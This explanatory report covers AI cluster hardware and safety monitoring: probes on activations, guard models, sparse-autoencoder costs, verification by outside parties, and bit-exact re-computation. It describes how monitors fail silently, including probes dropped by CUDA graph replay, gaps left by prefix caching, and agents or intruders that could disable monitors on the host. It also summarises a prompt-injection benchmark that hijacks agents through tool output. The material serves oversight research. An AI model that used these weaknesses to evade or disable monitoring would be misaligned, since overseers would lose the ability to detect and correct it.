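# How AI hardware design and safety monitoring depend on one another

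## The parts of an AI cluster and the points where monitoring attaches

An AI cluster is a group of computers on a fast shared network that trains AI models or runs them for users. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A large cluster has tens of thousands of accelerators. Monitoring an AI system means reading data from these machines, as they run or from records afterwards, to learn how the model behaves or what its operator uses the machines for.

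Hardware design limits what data anyone can read. Ordinary software can copy some data from memory, but no standard tool can inspect the data that cross certain links. Chips also take years to design and replace, so a monitor written today has to work with chips that engineers designed long before anyone asked for it.

### Who monitors, and what they need

A company that runs a model monitors it to catch misuse by customers or bad behaviour by the model itself. The company owns the machines and trusts its own software, so it rarely worries about forgery. Its problems are delay and coverage. A warning about a dangerous request is most useful before the answer goes out, and attackers will look for traffic the monitor misses. Coverage can be very high. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads whole conversations, including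 tool calls and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in bespoke or local setups.

Monitoring has different requirements when an outside party checks a company's or a government's claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, use two terms from computer security, calling the party that runs the hardware and makes claims about it the prover and the party that checks those claims the verifier. The prover might claim, for example, that a model passed agreed tests before its release, or that no undeclared training took place in a data centre. Delay matters much less to a verifier, who can often examine a record days later. But the prover controls the building and may be cheating, so the verifier needs evidence that the prover cannot forge. An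 activity log on the company's own server, which works well for the company's safety team, is nearly worthless to a verifier because the company could edit it.

The evidence also must not leak secrets, since the verifier may be a rival state and the machines hold model weights and user data worth stealing. One solution is to send the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically reconstruct the underlying data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and also requires that the prover be able to confirm that nothing except the correct hashes goes out. Developers already run monitors on live traffic, but proposals of this sort mostly exist only as designs. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

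### The path of a request

A user's question reaches the data centre as encrypted packets, small units of data with an address header. In the arrangement that Cankaya and colleagues treat as typical, the packets pass the router at the edge of the site still encrypted, and a gateway just inside decrypts them. A device in front of the gateway can therefore record sizes, timing and addresses, while a device behind it can read the question itself. Some operators encrypt their internal links as well, and then readable text first appears at the server. Engineers call traffic that enters or leaves the data centre north-south traffic, and traffic between machines inside it east-west traffic. (Some also count the accelerators' traffic with storage as north-south, a looser use that can confuse a reader of network diagrams.)

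A scheduler assigns the request to a server. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on serving systems from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a standard Nvidia server with eight GPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip link, connects the GPUs. Each GPU also has a 400-gigabit-per-second network card for exchanging data with GPUs in other servers. The server has a separate card for storage, so that bulk reads from disk do not slow traffic between GPUs.

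The host processor, an ordinary central processing unit, takes in the text and splits it into tokens, which are numbered words or fragments of words. This is the easiest place to attach a monitor that works on text, because the whole prompt and the whole answer pass through it. The host is a poor place for a verifier, because the prover chooses every program that runs there. A developer may also distrust the host if an intruder, or an AI agent with access to the machine, could switch the monitor off. One remedy is to run the monitor on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory.

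The tokens then go to the accelerator. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on GPU memory access, reports that DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights, which is more than any single GPU holds. The accelerator turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer combines attention, in which a token draws on the tokens before it, with a feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

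Activations are the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on how text becomes network traffic, give their size at one layer as

S = B × T × d × s

where B is the number of sequences processed together, T the tokens in each, d the count of numbers per token and s the bytes per number. For a single request of 1,000 tokens, with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, that comes to about 16 MB. A model of 80 layers would yield 1.3 GB for this one request if somebody kept everything. Nobody normally does, and serving software reuses the space as soon as later layers have no more need of it.

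A model's activations can reveal things that its text hides. A developer can read them with a probe, a small classifier that flags a property such as harmful intent. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe itself is the only additional computation, whereas monitoring with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of serving. Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini.

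The accelerator handles a request in two phases. It first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), feeding each new token back in as input for the next. Attention needs numbers called keys and values from every earlier token, and the accelerator stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Many operators now run prefill and decode on different servers and send the KV cache from one to the other.

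Large models also span several accelerators, so activations have to cross the interconnect, the links that join the chips. Avesani and colleagues find that traffic over NVLink, or over PCIe (the general-purpose connection inside a server), is hard to examine without special hardware. They find traffic between servers easier to inspect because many clusters use a protocol called RoCE v2, which wraps the data in ordinary internet packets that standard tools can often capture. However, the network cards can read accelerator memory directly, without involving the host processor, so a monitoring program on the host may never handle the data it is supposed to watch.

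The cluster reads from storage when a request begins and writes to it as the reply is generated. In Wu and colleagues' system, the decoding server saves the KV cache to disk each time it fills a block of, for example, 64 tokens, so that the next turn of the conversation can start from there. This matters most for AI agents, models that work through long tasks by calling tools. In their traces of coding tasks, agents averaged 157 rounds and a context of 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round. The system took the other 98.7% from the cache. A probe therefore gets fresh activations for only those 429 tokens, so a developer who wants a judgement on the whole context must have kept the probe's earlier scores.

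The answer goes back through the host and the gateway. Chatbots usually stream it, often one token per message, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token takes about 200 bytes. Because of streaming, a monitor that waits for the complete answer will produce its result after the user has read most of it, unless the operator holds the stream back.

Two other kinds of evidence come from outside this path. An accelerator with the right security hardware can issue an attestation, a report of which hardware, firmware and software are running, signed with a key held in the chip. Every chip also draws power, up to 700 watts for Nvidia's H100, which a meter on the supply line can record. Neither the attestation nor the power reading contains any of the conversation, so they can't be used to spot a harmful prompt, but they suit a verifier who has promised not to look at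 prompts. The chip's own telemetry, its reports of its power, temperature and utilisation, is more convenient than a meter but passes through software that the prover may control.

### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

A memory's capacity is how many bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can move in or out of it. The two vary almost independently. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a rough comparison: one stack of the newest HBM holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, a module of ordinary server memory holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second, and a flash card holds 4,096 GB and delivers 4 GB per second.

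Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode, because the accelerator must read the model's weights again for every token it generates. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second. At that rate, reading the 16 GB of weights in LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model, takes 4.8 milliseconds, so one user can get at most about 210 tokens per second, however fast the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic units but a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second, which raises the limit to 300 tokens per second.

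Operators get more out of each pass by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights then produces a token for everybody in the batch. Each user brings a separate KV cache, though, and here capacity runs out. For one request at two bytes per number the cache takes

2 × L × h × d<sub>head</sub> × n × 2 bytes

with L layers, h key-value heads (parallel units of attention), d<sub>head</sub> numbers per head and n tokens; the leading 2 stands for keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate 537 MB for LLaMA-3 8B at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, more than the model's own weights. Newer designs compress the cache heavily, and DeepSeek R1 needs only 1 GB per user at 32,000 tokens. Batches undo much of that saving. *PipeMax* (2026), a paper on high-volume inference, gives the case of 512 simultaneous requests of 1,024 tokens each on the model Qwen3-32B, which need about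 133 GB of cache. The cache also has to be read at every step, which is why the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) treats its demand for bandwidth as potentially no less important than its size.

A monitor on the accelerator competes with the model for memory, because it has to store its own weights, and for bandwidth whenever it copies activations elsewhere. Arithmetic capacity is less scarce. Ma and Patterson note that Nvidia's peak 64-bit arithmetic rate grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and during decode much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. This favours monitors that do a little extra computation on data already in the chip over monitors that send the data off the chip for analysis.

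### Training traffic and inference traffic

Inference means running a finished model, as in the request above. Training adjusts the model's weights and puts a different load on the network. After each batch of examples, the accelerators compute gradients, which give the direction and size of each weight's adjustment. When several copies of the model train in parallel, the accelerators must combine the copies' gradients before the next step. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of gradients at two bytes per number. With the common methods that Avesani and colleagues analyse, each copy sends nearly twice that, about 32 GB, at every update.

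When inference is split across several chips, they exchange small messages at every layer, and the next token cannot be generated until those messages arrive. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), which tests training on linked Apple computers, describes inference as sensitive to delay and training as sensitive to total throughput. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from the training of a 145-billion-parameter model, in which bursts of traffic alternated with computation in a regular pattern.

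An observer who cannot read the packets might therefore still guess from traffic volume and timing whether a cluster is training or serving. The guess could be wrong, because the measurements come from operators with no reason to disguise their work, and because inference now also sends large KV caches across the network when prefill and decode run on separate servers.

### Dependence in both directions

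Attestation shows how monitoring depends on hardware. A chip without a protected signing key cannot attest, whatever software is added later, because the owner could copy any key they installed and use it to sign false reports. The chip has to be replaced with a new one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that it might take one to four years to build new verification features into all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to drop out of frontier development. They call the first range a rough guess, and the second assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing at its recent pace. Even the lowest total, 3.7 years, is longer than the planning horizon of most AI policy. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, conclude from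 such lead times that the research cannot wait until a need arises.

A monitor that needs its own memory works only if someone has reserved that memory. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes 140 GB, and an H200 has 141 GB. An operator who plans for the weights alone has almost no room for the KV cache, let alone for a guard model, which is a separate model that screens prompts before the main one answers. Probes need far less memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that a probe attached to a small serving model used 1 GB less memory at peak than a pipeline with the smallest guard model tested, and ran more than twice as fast. But a developer who wants the broader judgement of a guard model has to ask for the extra memory when the company sizes its servers.

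The table sets out the parts of the cluster by what they expose. A verifier's trust is conditional in every row.

| Hardware part | What it exposes | Who can trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and north-south links | Packets; readable text once decrypted | Developer; verifier if both sides can check the tap, the device that copies the traffic |
| Host processor | Prompts, answers, tool calls | Developer, unless an intruder controls the host; verifier only with attested software |
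| Accelerator and HBM | Weights, activations, KV cache | Developer; verifier only with attested software |
| Interconnect | Activations, gradients and KV cache in transit; volume and timing | Developer; verifier with taps that both sides have vetted |
| Storage | Saved KV caches, model copies, logs | Developer; verifier if it received hashes at the time |
| Security hardware in the chip | Signed reports of hardware, firmware and software | Both, as far as they trust the chip's maker and its resistance to tampering |
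| Power supply | Electrical load over time | Developer; verifier if it can secure the meter and the wiring |

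## Accelerator memory and the cost of reading a model's activations

Activations are short-lived. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) puts one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model at about 26 milliseconds, and the serving software may overwrite a layer's output well before the pass ends. A monitor therefore has to read activations on the accelerator while the model runs, unless the operator pays to save them to disk. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, which makes activations more valuable as evidence.

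That evidence is useful mainly to developers, because a verifier has little reason to trust a probe inside software that the prover controls.

### How a probe runs inside a serving engine

A serving engine is software that groups users' requests into batches and runs the model on them. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built a monitor as a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters and 42 layers.

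When the engine starts, it loads the probe's weights into the accelerator's memory beside the model's own. A batch of requests then enters the model. Each layer outputs a vector of 3,584 numbers for every token, and the next layer adds its own results to that vector. At each layer that the probe watches, the plug-in multiplies the vector by the probe's weights before the next layer changes it. For a linear probe, the simplest sort, the calculation is

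score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of 3,584 weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. This takes about 3,600 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly nine billion.

The probe gives every token a score, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one judgement about the request. It can use the last token's score, the average or the highest. Kramár and colleagues found that this choice mattered when they built probes for Gemini at Google. They report that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long, where averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a few harmful ones. Their newer designs give more weight to the highest scores. They also paired the probe with a prompted language model, which needs more compute, so that the probe screens all the traffic and the language model handles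 only part of it.

Finally, the monitor compares its score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system might, depending on the operator's rules, stop the answer, pass the conversation to a stronger monitor or queue it for human review. A token's activation depends only on the text so far, so the monitor can update its score with each new token, and the system can act before the answer is finished.

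How a developer implements a probe in the engine can matter more than the probe's size. Spanioli and David tested two implementations of the same 1,000 linear probes, both averaging over all tokens at all 42 layers. One stored every layer's output and applied the probes at the end of the pass, which cut throughput (the number of tokens the server produces per second) by 14.9% and the room for KV cache by 23.5%. The other updated each probe's running total as soon as a layer finished, which cut throughput by only 4.2% and cache room by 0.7%.

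Most of the gap comes from the amount of data stored. The engine processed up to 8,192 tokens per step, and the outputs of 42 layers for that many tokens take about 2.5 GB at two bytes per number. The storing version also carried 588 KiB per request between steps, enough for a 32-bit average of every number at every layer. The running totals took 3.9 KiB, or about one 32-bit number per probe.

### Guard models, raw-activation probes and SAE probes

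The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from an AI security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, uses open guard models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters for comparison. At two bytes per weight, these models occupy 1.2 to 18 GB, not counting their KV caches. A guard model also has to process the whole text again through its own layers. Running it only once, at the end, usually produces a result too late for a streamed answer, while running it at every token means the operator has to run a second model throughout. Even the smallest guard pipeline in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* was slower than a probe and needed more memory.

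Guard models can run on a different accelerator, where they take no memory from the main model. They can check text from any model, so they keep working when the developer replaces the main one. A probe works only on the model whose activations it learned from, so Ant Group's team had to adapt its probe to each of 29 open models.

Probes on raw activations are tiny. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights and takes up 7 KB. It adds almost no delay, and many such probes can share an accelerator with the model. Their weakness is that a developer who sees a high score can't tell from the weights what caused it.

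Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a partial remedy. An SAE turns an activation into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. People or other models can label many of the features from the text that activates them. One feature in the GateWatch experiments is labeled "promotional offers related to insurance or service policies". A probe built on such features can show which of them contributed to an alarm. But the SAE's encoder, which computes the features, needs a lot of memory.

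### What an SAE costs on Gemma-2-9B

The encoder is a matrix with one row per feature and one column for each number in the activation. With 16,384 features, 3,584 numbers and 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, it takes

16,384 × 3,584 × 2 bytes = 117 MB

for one layer. Developers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so covering all 42 layers takes 4.9 GB. Spanioli and David's own figure of 4,709 MiB agrees with this once the small extra constants are included. An SAE with 131,072 features would take eight times as much.

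That memory would otherwise hold users' conversations. Gemma-2-9B's published configuration has eight key-value heads with 256 numbers each, so every token in the KV cache takes

2 × 42 × 8 × 256 × 2 bytes = 344,064 bytes.

The SAE encoders therefore take up memory that could hold the cache for 14,336 tokens, or 1.75 conversations at the model's maximum length of 8,192 tokens. An eight-billion-parameter guard model, at 16 GB, displaces the cache for about 46,500 tokens. A linear probe on one layer displaces about a fiftieth of the cache for one token.

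The figure changes with sliding-window attention, which Gemma-2-9B uses in every other layer. Those 21 layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, so an engine can discard their older keys and values. A full-length conversation then needs 2.1 GB instead of 2.8 GB, and the same encoders displace 2.3 full-length conversations, or about 19,100 tokens. Conversations shorter than 4,096 tokens need as much memory as before, because they have no keys and values old enough to discard. In general, the less KV cache a model needs per conversation, the more conversations an SAE of a given size displaces.

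Spanioli and David measured the effect on a single Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The table gives their results for 1,000 probes that evaluate each request by its last token, relative to the same engine without probes.

| Probe design | Weights (MiB) | KV-cache capacity kept | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 20 only | 6.8 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Full SAE, layer 20 only | 115 | 98.7% | 95.8% |
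| Linear, all 42 layers | 287 | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| Small neural networks, all 42 layers | 4,594 | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Full SAE, all 42 layers | 4,709 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| GateWatch, up to 42 layers | 30 | 99.8% | 97.5% |

Running an SAE on one layer takes a manageable amount of memory, but extracting features from every layer can take too much. The 17% loss of cache capacity is more than the encoders' weights alone would explain, probably because the engine also needs working space for the features as it computes them. A version that combined all 16,384 features across every token at all 42 layers needed about 10 GiB of working space per step and did not fit in memory.

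The choice of 1,000 probes also affects the comparison. All the probes can share one SAE, so it takes the same amount of memory for one probe as for a thousand. Each small neural network has its own weights, so a developer using only ten would need about 46 MiB.

### GateWatch

GateWatch reduces this overhead by computing only the features that some probe uses. It converts each feature to a single bit, which is 1 if the feature's value passes a threshold. The system can record whether a feature fired on the latest token, has fired on any token so far, or has fired at least twice. A small logical rule then combines the bits.

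Spanioli and David illustrate this with a spam filter that has two features, one for commercial offers and one for personal names or forms of address. In "Get your free prize", the offer feature fires and the last token is not a name, so the rule flags the message. "Thanks, John" passes because it ends in a name. The main experiments allowed at most five logic gates per rule. Such a rule has at most six input bits and so at most 64 possible cases, which means the accelerator can look up each answer in a 64-bit table.

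An average GateWatch probe uses 3.8 features and takes 26 KiB. With 1,000 probes reading all layers and tokens, the server kept 97% of its throughput and 99.8% of its KV-cache capacity. SAE probes that also kept only the encoder rows they needed, but used more features, reduced throughput to 66% and cache capacity to 72% in the same setting. Under live traffic of eight requests per second, GateWatch lengthened the slowest 1% of gaps between tokens by 5.5%, while those SAE probes lengthened them by 95.5%. Most of the 1,000 rules were synthetic, made by swapping new features into 48 real ones, so these runs measure overhead, not accuracy.

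The researchers measured accuracy on 24 classification tasks, such as detecting spam, toxicity or clickbait and judging whether one sentence follows from another. GateWatch averaged 80.49%, against 81.66% for probes on all 16,384 features of one SAE, a difference within statistical error. However, GateWatch read every layer and token, while the SAE probes read only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to that token and layer, GateWatch scored 74.02%.

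Plain linear probes on raw activations scored 83.76%, higher than either, with the same restricted access as the SAE probes. When Spanioli and David updated linear probes layer by layer across all tokens, the server kept 95.8% of its throughput and 99.3% of its cache capacity. In these tests, SAE features did not make the monitor more accurate or save much throughput or memory, so the argument for using them depends on whether people can understand the rules.

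People sometimes can't make sense of the rules that GateWatch finds. For a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, its rule uses features labelled "crisis and emergency terminology" and "phrases indicating social awareness or activism", which have no obvious connection with the task. Another model wrote these labels, and Spanioli and David warn that some are vague or wrong. They have not tested whether people understand the rules better than they understand the largest weights of a linear probe.

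GateWatch also works better when the answer depends on what the text mentions. On 13 such tasks it beat the full SAE probes by 2.6 points on average, but it trailed them by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that depend on how parts of the text relate to each other. This is a worry for safety monitoring because whether an AI agent's action is a violation may depend on its instructions.

### Delay in a working server

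Gao measured the overhead of reading activations separately from the overhead of analysing them. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, copying out one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. The copied data took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on text length. These figures exclude the probe itself, so they are a lower limit on the overhead of monitoring.

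SingProbe's test is more complete because it includes the probe itself. The probe reads a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of the model. A small attention block combines them and, at each token, scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer so far and the risk that the answer contains invented facts. The team tested it on the model Ling-3.0-flash with 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers and 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

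The gap between output tokens grew by less than 0.5% in every test. When the probe also scored the prompt, the wait for the first token grew by 0.86% to 2.25%. The highest figure has a standard deviation of 4.86 percentage points, so it could easily be noise. With the probe switched off during the prompt, the wait should not have changed, yet it still measured between 1.9% shorter and 1.1% longer. Scoring the prompt probably adds about 1% to the wait for the first token.

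Reading more layers improved SingProbe only slightly. It scored 0.965 out of a perfect 1 at ranking unsafe answers above safe ones when it read only the last layer, and 0.968 when it read three. Going from three layers to eight made almost no further difference. If that holds for other models, developers can avoid most of the memory use shown in the table above by choosing a few layers well. Extra layers did help GateWatch, whose accuracy rose from 74% to 79% when its probes could use all layers instead of one. But those probes were limited to a handful of yes-or-no features, while SingProbe works with the full activation.

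The score can also give early warning of unsafe answers. Ant Group's team took 500 prompts, each with the harmless beginning of an answer, and had the model finish every one eight times. A separate guard model judged about 2% of the completed answers unsafe where SingProbe had scored the beginning lowest, and 43% where it had scored the beginning highest. An operator could therefore step in before anything harmful appears, but stepping in on the highest-scoring beginnings would interrupt a safe answer more than half the time.

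Acting on an alarm can take far longer than raising one. The same team built a version for AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, in which an alarm brings in a second copy of the model to steer the answer away from medical errors. An answer took 37.3 seconds without monitoring, and the monitor's scores added an estimated 0.06 seconds. Running both copies from start to finish took 60.9 seconds. When the second copy ran for only 64 tokens after an alarm, an answer took an estimated 39.2 seconds. With this shorter intervention, 24.3% of the wrong answers no longer counted as wrong, compared with 25.0% when the intervention had no such limit. The second copy also needs its own KV cache, so the operator has to keep memory free for it even if no alarm occurs.

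### How faster serving can silence a monitor

Python code on the host processor normally launches a GPU's operations one at a time. During decode, each operation is so short that the GPU can sit idle until the next one is launched. Serving engines avoid this wait by recording the whole sequence of operations once and replaying it as a unit. Nvidia calls such a recording a CUDA graph. A replay repeats the GPU operations on new data but doesn't run the Python code that surrounded them.

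Suppose a developer adds a probe as a Python function that runs after layer 20. The function runs once while the engine records the graph, and each replay repeats only the function's GPU operations. The rest of the function does not run during replay, including any line that adds to a counter, writes a score to a log or sends an alarm.

Sampling makes this worse. If the function reads only one call in eight to save time, the engine may record a call that the function skips, and the graph will then contain no probe. The server keeps answering without errors, and its operators see no alarms, just as they would if all the traffic were harmless.

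Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*. Their probes check whether a compressed KV cache still matches the original data rather than looking for harmful intent, but they attach to the engine in a similar way, so they can fail in the same way.

The team accepted a probe as live only if two counters, one on the host and one on the GPU, each rose by exactly the amount calculated in advance from the number of calls and replays. They had concluded that a server starting and running normally is no evidence that its probe is working. An earlier, looser check of coverage over the probe's whole lifetime had passed a dead probe. To stop sampling from disappearing, they chose what to observe before recording and kept that choice the same in every replay. They also wrote a combined GPU operation that reduced the overhead of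 each reading by a factor of 24.

With graphs switched on, monitoring one of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B reduced throughput by 0.94%, which is within measurement noise, while monitoring all 28 reduced it by 10.16%. Switching graphs off lets ordinary Python run again but loses the speed that graphs provide, and the probes themselves can add a lot of overhead. In the worst case that Wei and colleagues measured, with one request at a time and every call sampled, the overhead was 113%.

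Their probes also failed for reasons unrelated to graphs. One overwrote its own records from layer to layer, another read memory that held no valid data, and a third was on a code path that the model never used. Each time, the experiment finished normally and gave plausible numbers. The team now checks in a fixed order whether each probe covers the right layers, whether its values have a sensible size, and whether they pass internal consistency tests. If one check fails, the team throws out the results that depend on it.

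GateWatch avoids the graph problem by doing its calculations entirely in GPU operations that the engine records along with the model. Spanioli and David compared 7,014 of its live decisions with those of a separate implementation and found 14 differences, which they attribute to rounding near the thresholds. This test would catch a probe that had already stopped working but not one that stops after a later software update, so a developer needs something like Wei and colleagues' counters running all the time, or regular test prompts that should trigger an alarm.

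Prefix caching also leaves gaps because it reuses stored keys and values from earlier text, so a probe gets no fresh activations for the reused part. A GateWatch rule that checks whether a feature has fired anywhere in the conversation will miss that part unless the engine has saved the earlier bits. Spanioli and David turned prefix caching off for their main throughput tests, although AI agents depend on it heavily.

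Reused memory is a related hazard. In an experimental cache that Wei and colleagues tested, the engine gave a new request a freed slot that still held the previous request's data, and the model answered with a code from someone else's document. GateWatch stores its bits in per-request slots that the engine assigns, so if the engine failed to clear a slot, one user's alarm would pass to the next user.

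### Why a cheap probe may still be a poor one

Low overhead makes it practical for a developer to run a probe, but Gao shows that it guarantees little else. He tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions in a tool's output are meant to hijack an AI agent. The probe read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after the agent had received the malicious text to predict whether the agent would carry out the attack.

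The probe was good by the usual measure: given one attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker and one in which it did not, it scored the first higher 92% of the time. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and few can tolerate many false alarms. Gao used separate data to set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. At that setting, the probe flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker at least once, and a second probe, which used only the last token, flagged two. When Gao allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, the second probe flagged 20, but its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%.

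The test was small, with fewer than the 40 harmful cases Gao had planned for, and it covered only one layer of one model. His other experiments are more favourable to probes. In one, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. At the 5% setting it caught 72% of refusals, while a monitor that used only the text caught 61% and raised more false alarms. Reading activations helped there, but 72% was still below Gao's 80% minimum.

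SingProbe's results also depend on the model it reads. On existing prompts and answers, it had an F1 score of 0.873 for response safety, compared with 0.860 for the best guard model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score. In a harder test, where the models wrote their own answers, SingProbe beat the best guard model on Ling-3.0-flash (0.65 to 0.60) but lost on the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny (0.47 to 0.58). No human labelled these answers. The team used the majority vote of the other monitors as the correct label, so the scores partly measure how well the monitors agree.

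A probe that needs very little computation can check every step of an agent's work, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The operator therefore has to set the threshold for whole tasks, which takes many examples of complete, harmless tasks. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. In his last experiment, with an agent that used a web browser, he had only 23, too few to set any threshold.

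## Chip arithmetic and checking work by running it again

A verifier that cannot trust a probe or a log on the prover's machines can rerun part of the work, a method researchers call re-computation. The prover records each input, each output and the settings used. The verifier picks some records at random, runs the declared model on the recorded inputs using hardware it trusts, and compares the results. If the prover served a different model or made up the outputs, the results should differ.

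Checking an answer takes less time than generating it because the verifier already has the whole answer and can run the prompt and answer through the model in one parallel pass, as in prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode.

An honest prover's results may also fail to match when the work is run again. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose its most likely token. As long as honest results vary like this, a cheating prover can blame any mismatch on the hardware.

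### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can hold only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

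256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Both answers follow the rules of the format. Real GPU programs often keep the running total at higher precision, typically about 24 binary digits, in which case both orders give 258. But the same problem returns with larger numbers, and at 24 digits 16,777,216 behaves as 256 does above. The GPU also rounds the total back to bfloat16 before the next layer, and a tiny difference in the total can change the rounded result.

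Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of up to thousands of products, and a GPU splits these sums among many units working in parallel. Nvidia's closed-source matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) according to the shape of the matrices, which depends partly on the number of requests in the batch. For some shapes, cuBLAS uses a method called split-K, which cuts each sum into parts, gives them to different units and adds up the results. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found a case on Nvidia's GB300 in which cuBLAS cut a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

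Software updates can change the order too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming toolkit. Updating from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

Tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices, differ between chip generations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out the order in which they add products of 16-bit numbers. On Ampere chips such as the A100, a tensor core adds eight products to the running total, drops the digits that don't fit, and then adds the next eight. On Hopper chips such as the H100, it adds all sixteen products to the total in one step and keeps one more binary digit. This order is built into the hardware, so no software setting can make an H100's tensor cores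 add as an A100's do.

Very little of this variation is random. Cankaya ran unmodified serving engines on rented GPUs and got identical bits on every repeat, as long as the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the AI model across GPUs stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Outputs matched between different A100s, and between the H100 and the H200. They differed between the A100 and the A40, although Nvidia sells both as Ampere chips, so a verifier needs the exact GPU model and not only the generation.

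Cankaya found one source of true randomness, atomic addition, in which many units add to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. Among the serving kernels tested, it appeared only in some that unpack weights stored as small integers.

### Forcing every run to give the same bits

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a set of such kernels in 2025. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiply throughput for these kernels compared with cuBLAS, so the same matrix work takes about a quarter more GPU time.

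DeepSeek seems to have avoided most of this slowdown with its V4 model, whose software is batch-invariant and deterministic in both training and serving. Yang and colleagues write that DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and dropped split-K where kernels didn't need it. During training, each processor within the GPU writes to its own buffer, and the software then adds the buffers in a fixed order instead of using atomic additions. The compiler uses approximate arithmetic only when a programmer asks for it. DeepSeek reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats standard split-K in most major cases, though this is the company's account of its own software.

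Once results repeat exactly, a verifier can check a computation by rerunning it and comparing the bytes. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's service that works this way. Each request specifies the GPU generation, driver version, software package and random seed. The operator publishes an encrypted record of the result, which anyone can challenge for a fixed period. If someone does, a committee reruns the request, and the operator loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of the committee get the same bytes. The committee must use the same generation of chip as the operator. A verifier checking a rival state's data centre would likewise need a stock of matching chips, and could hardly rely on a deposit to deter cheating.

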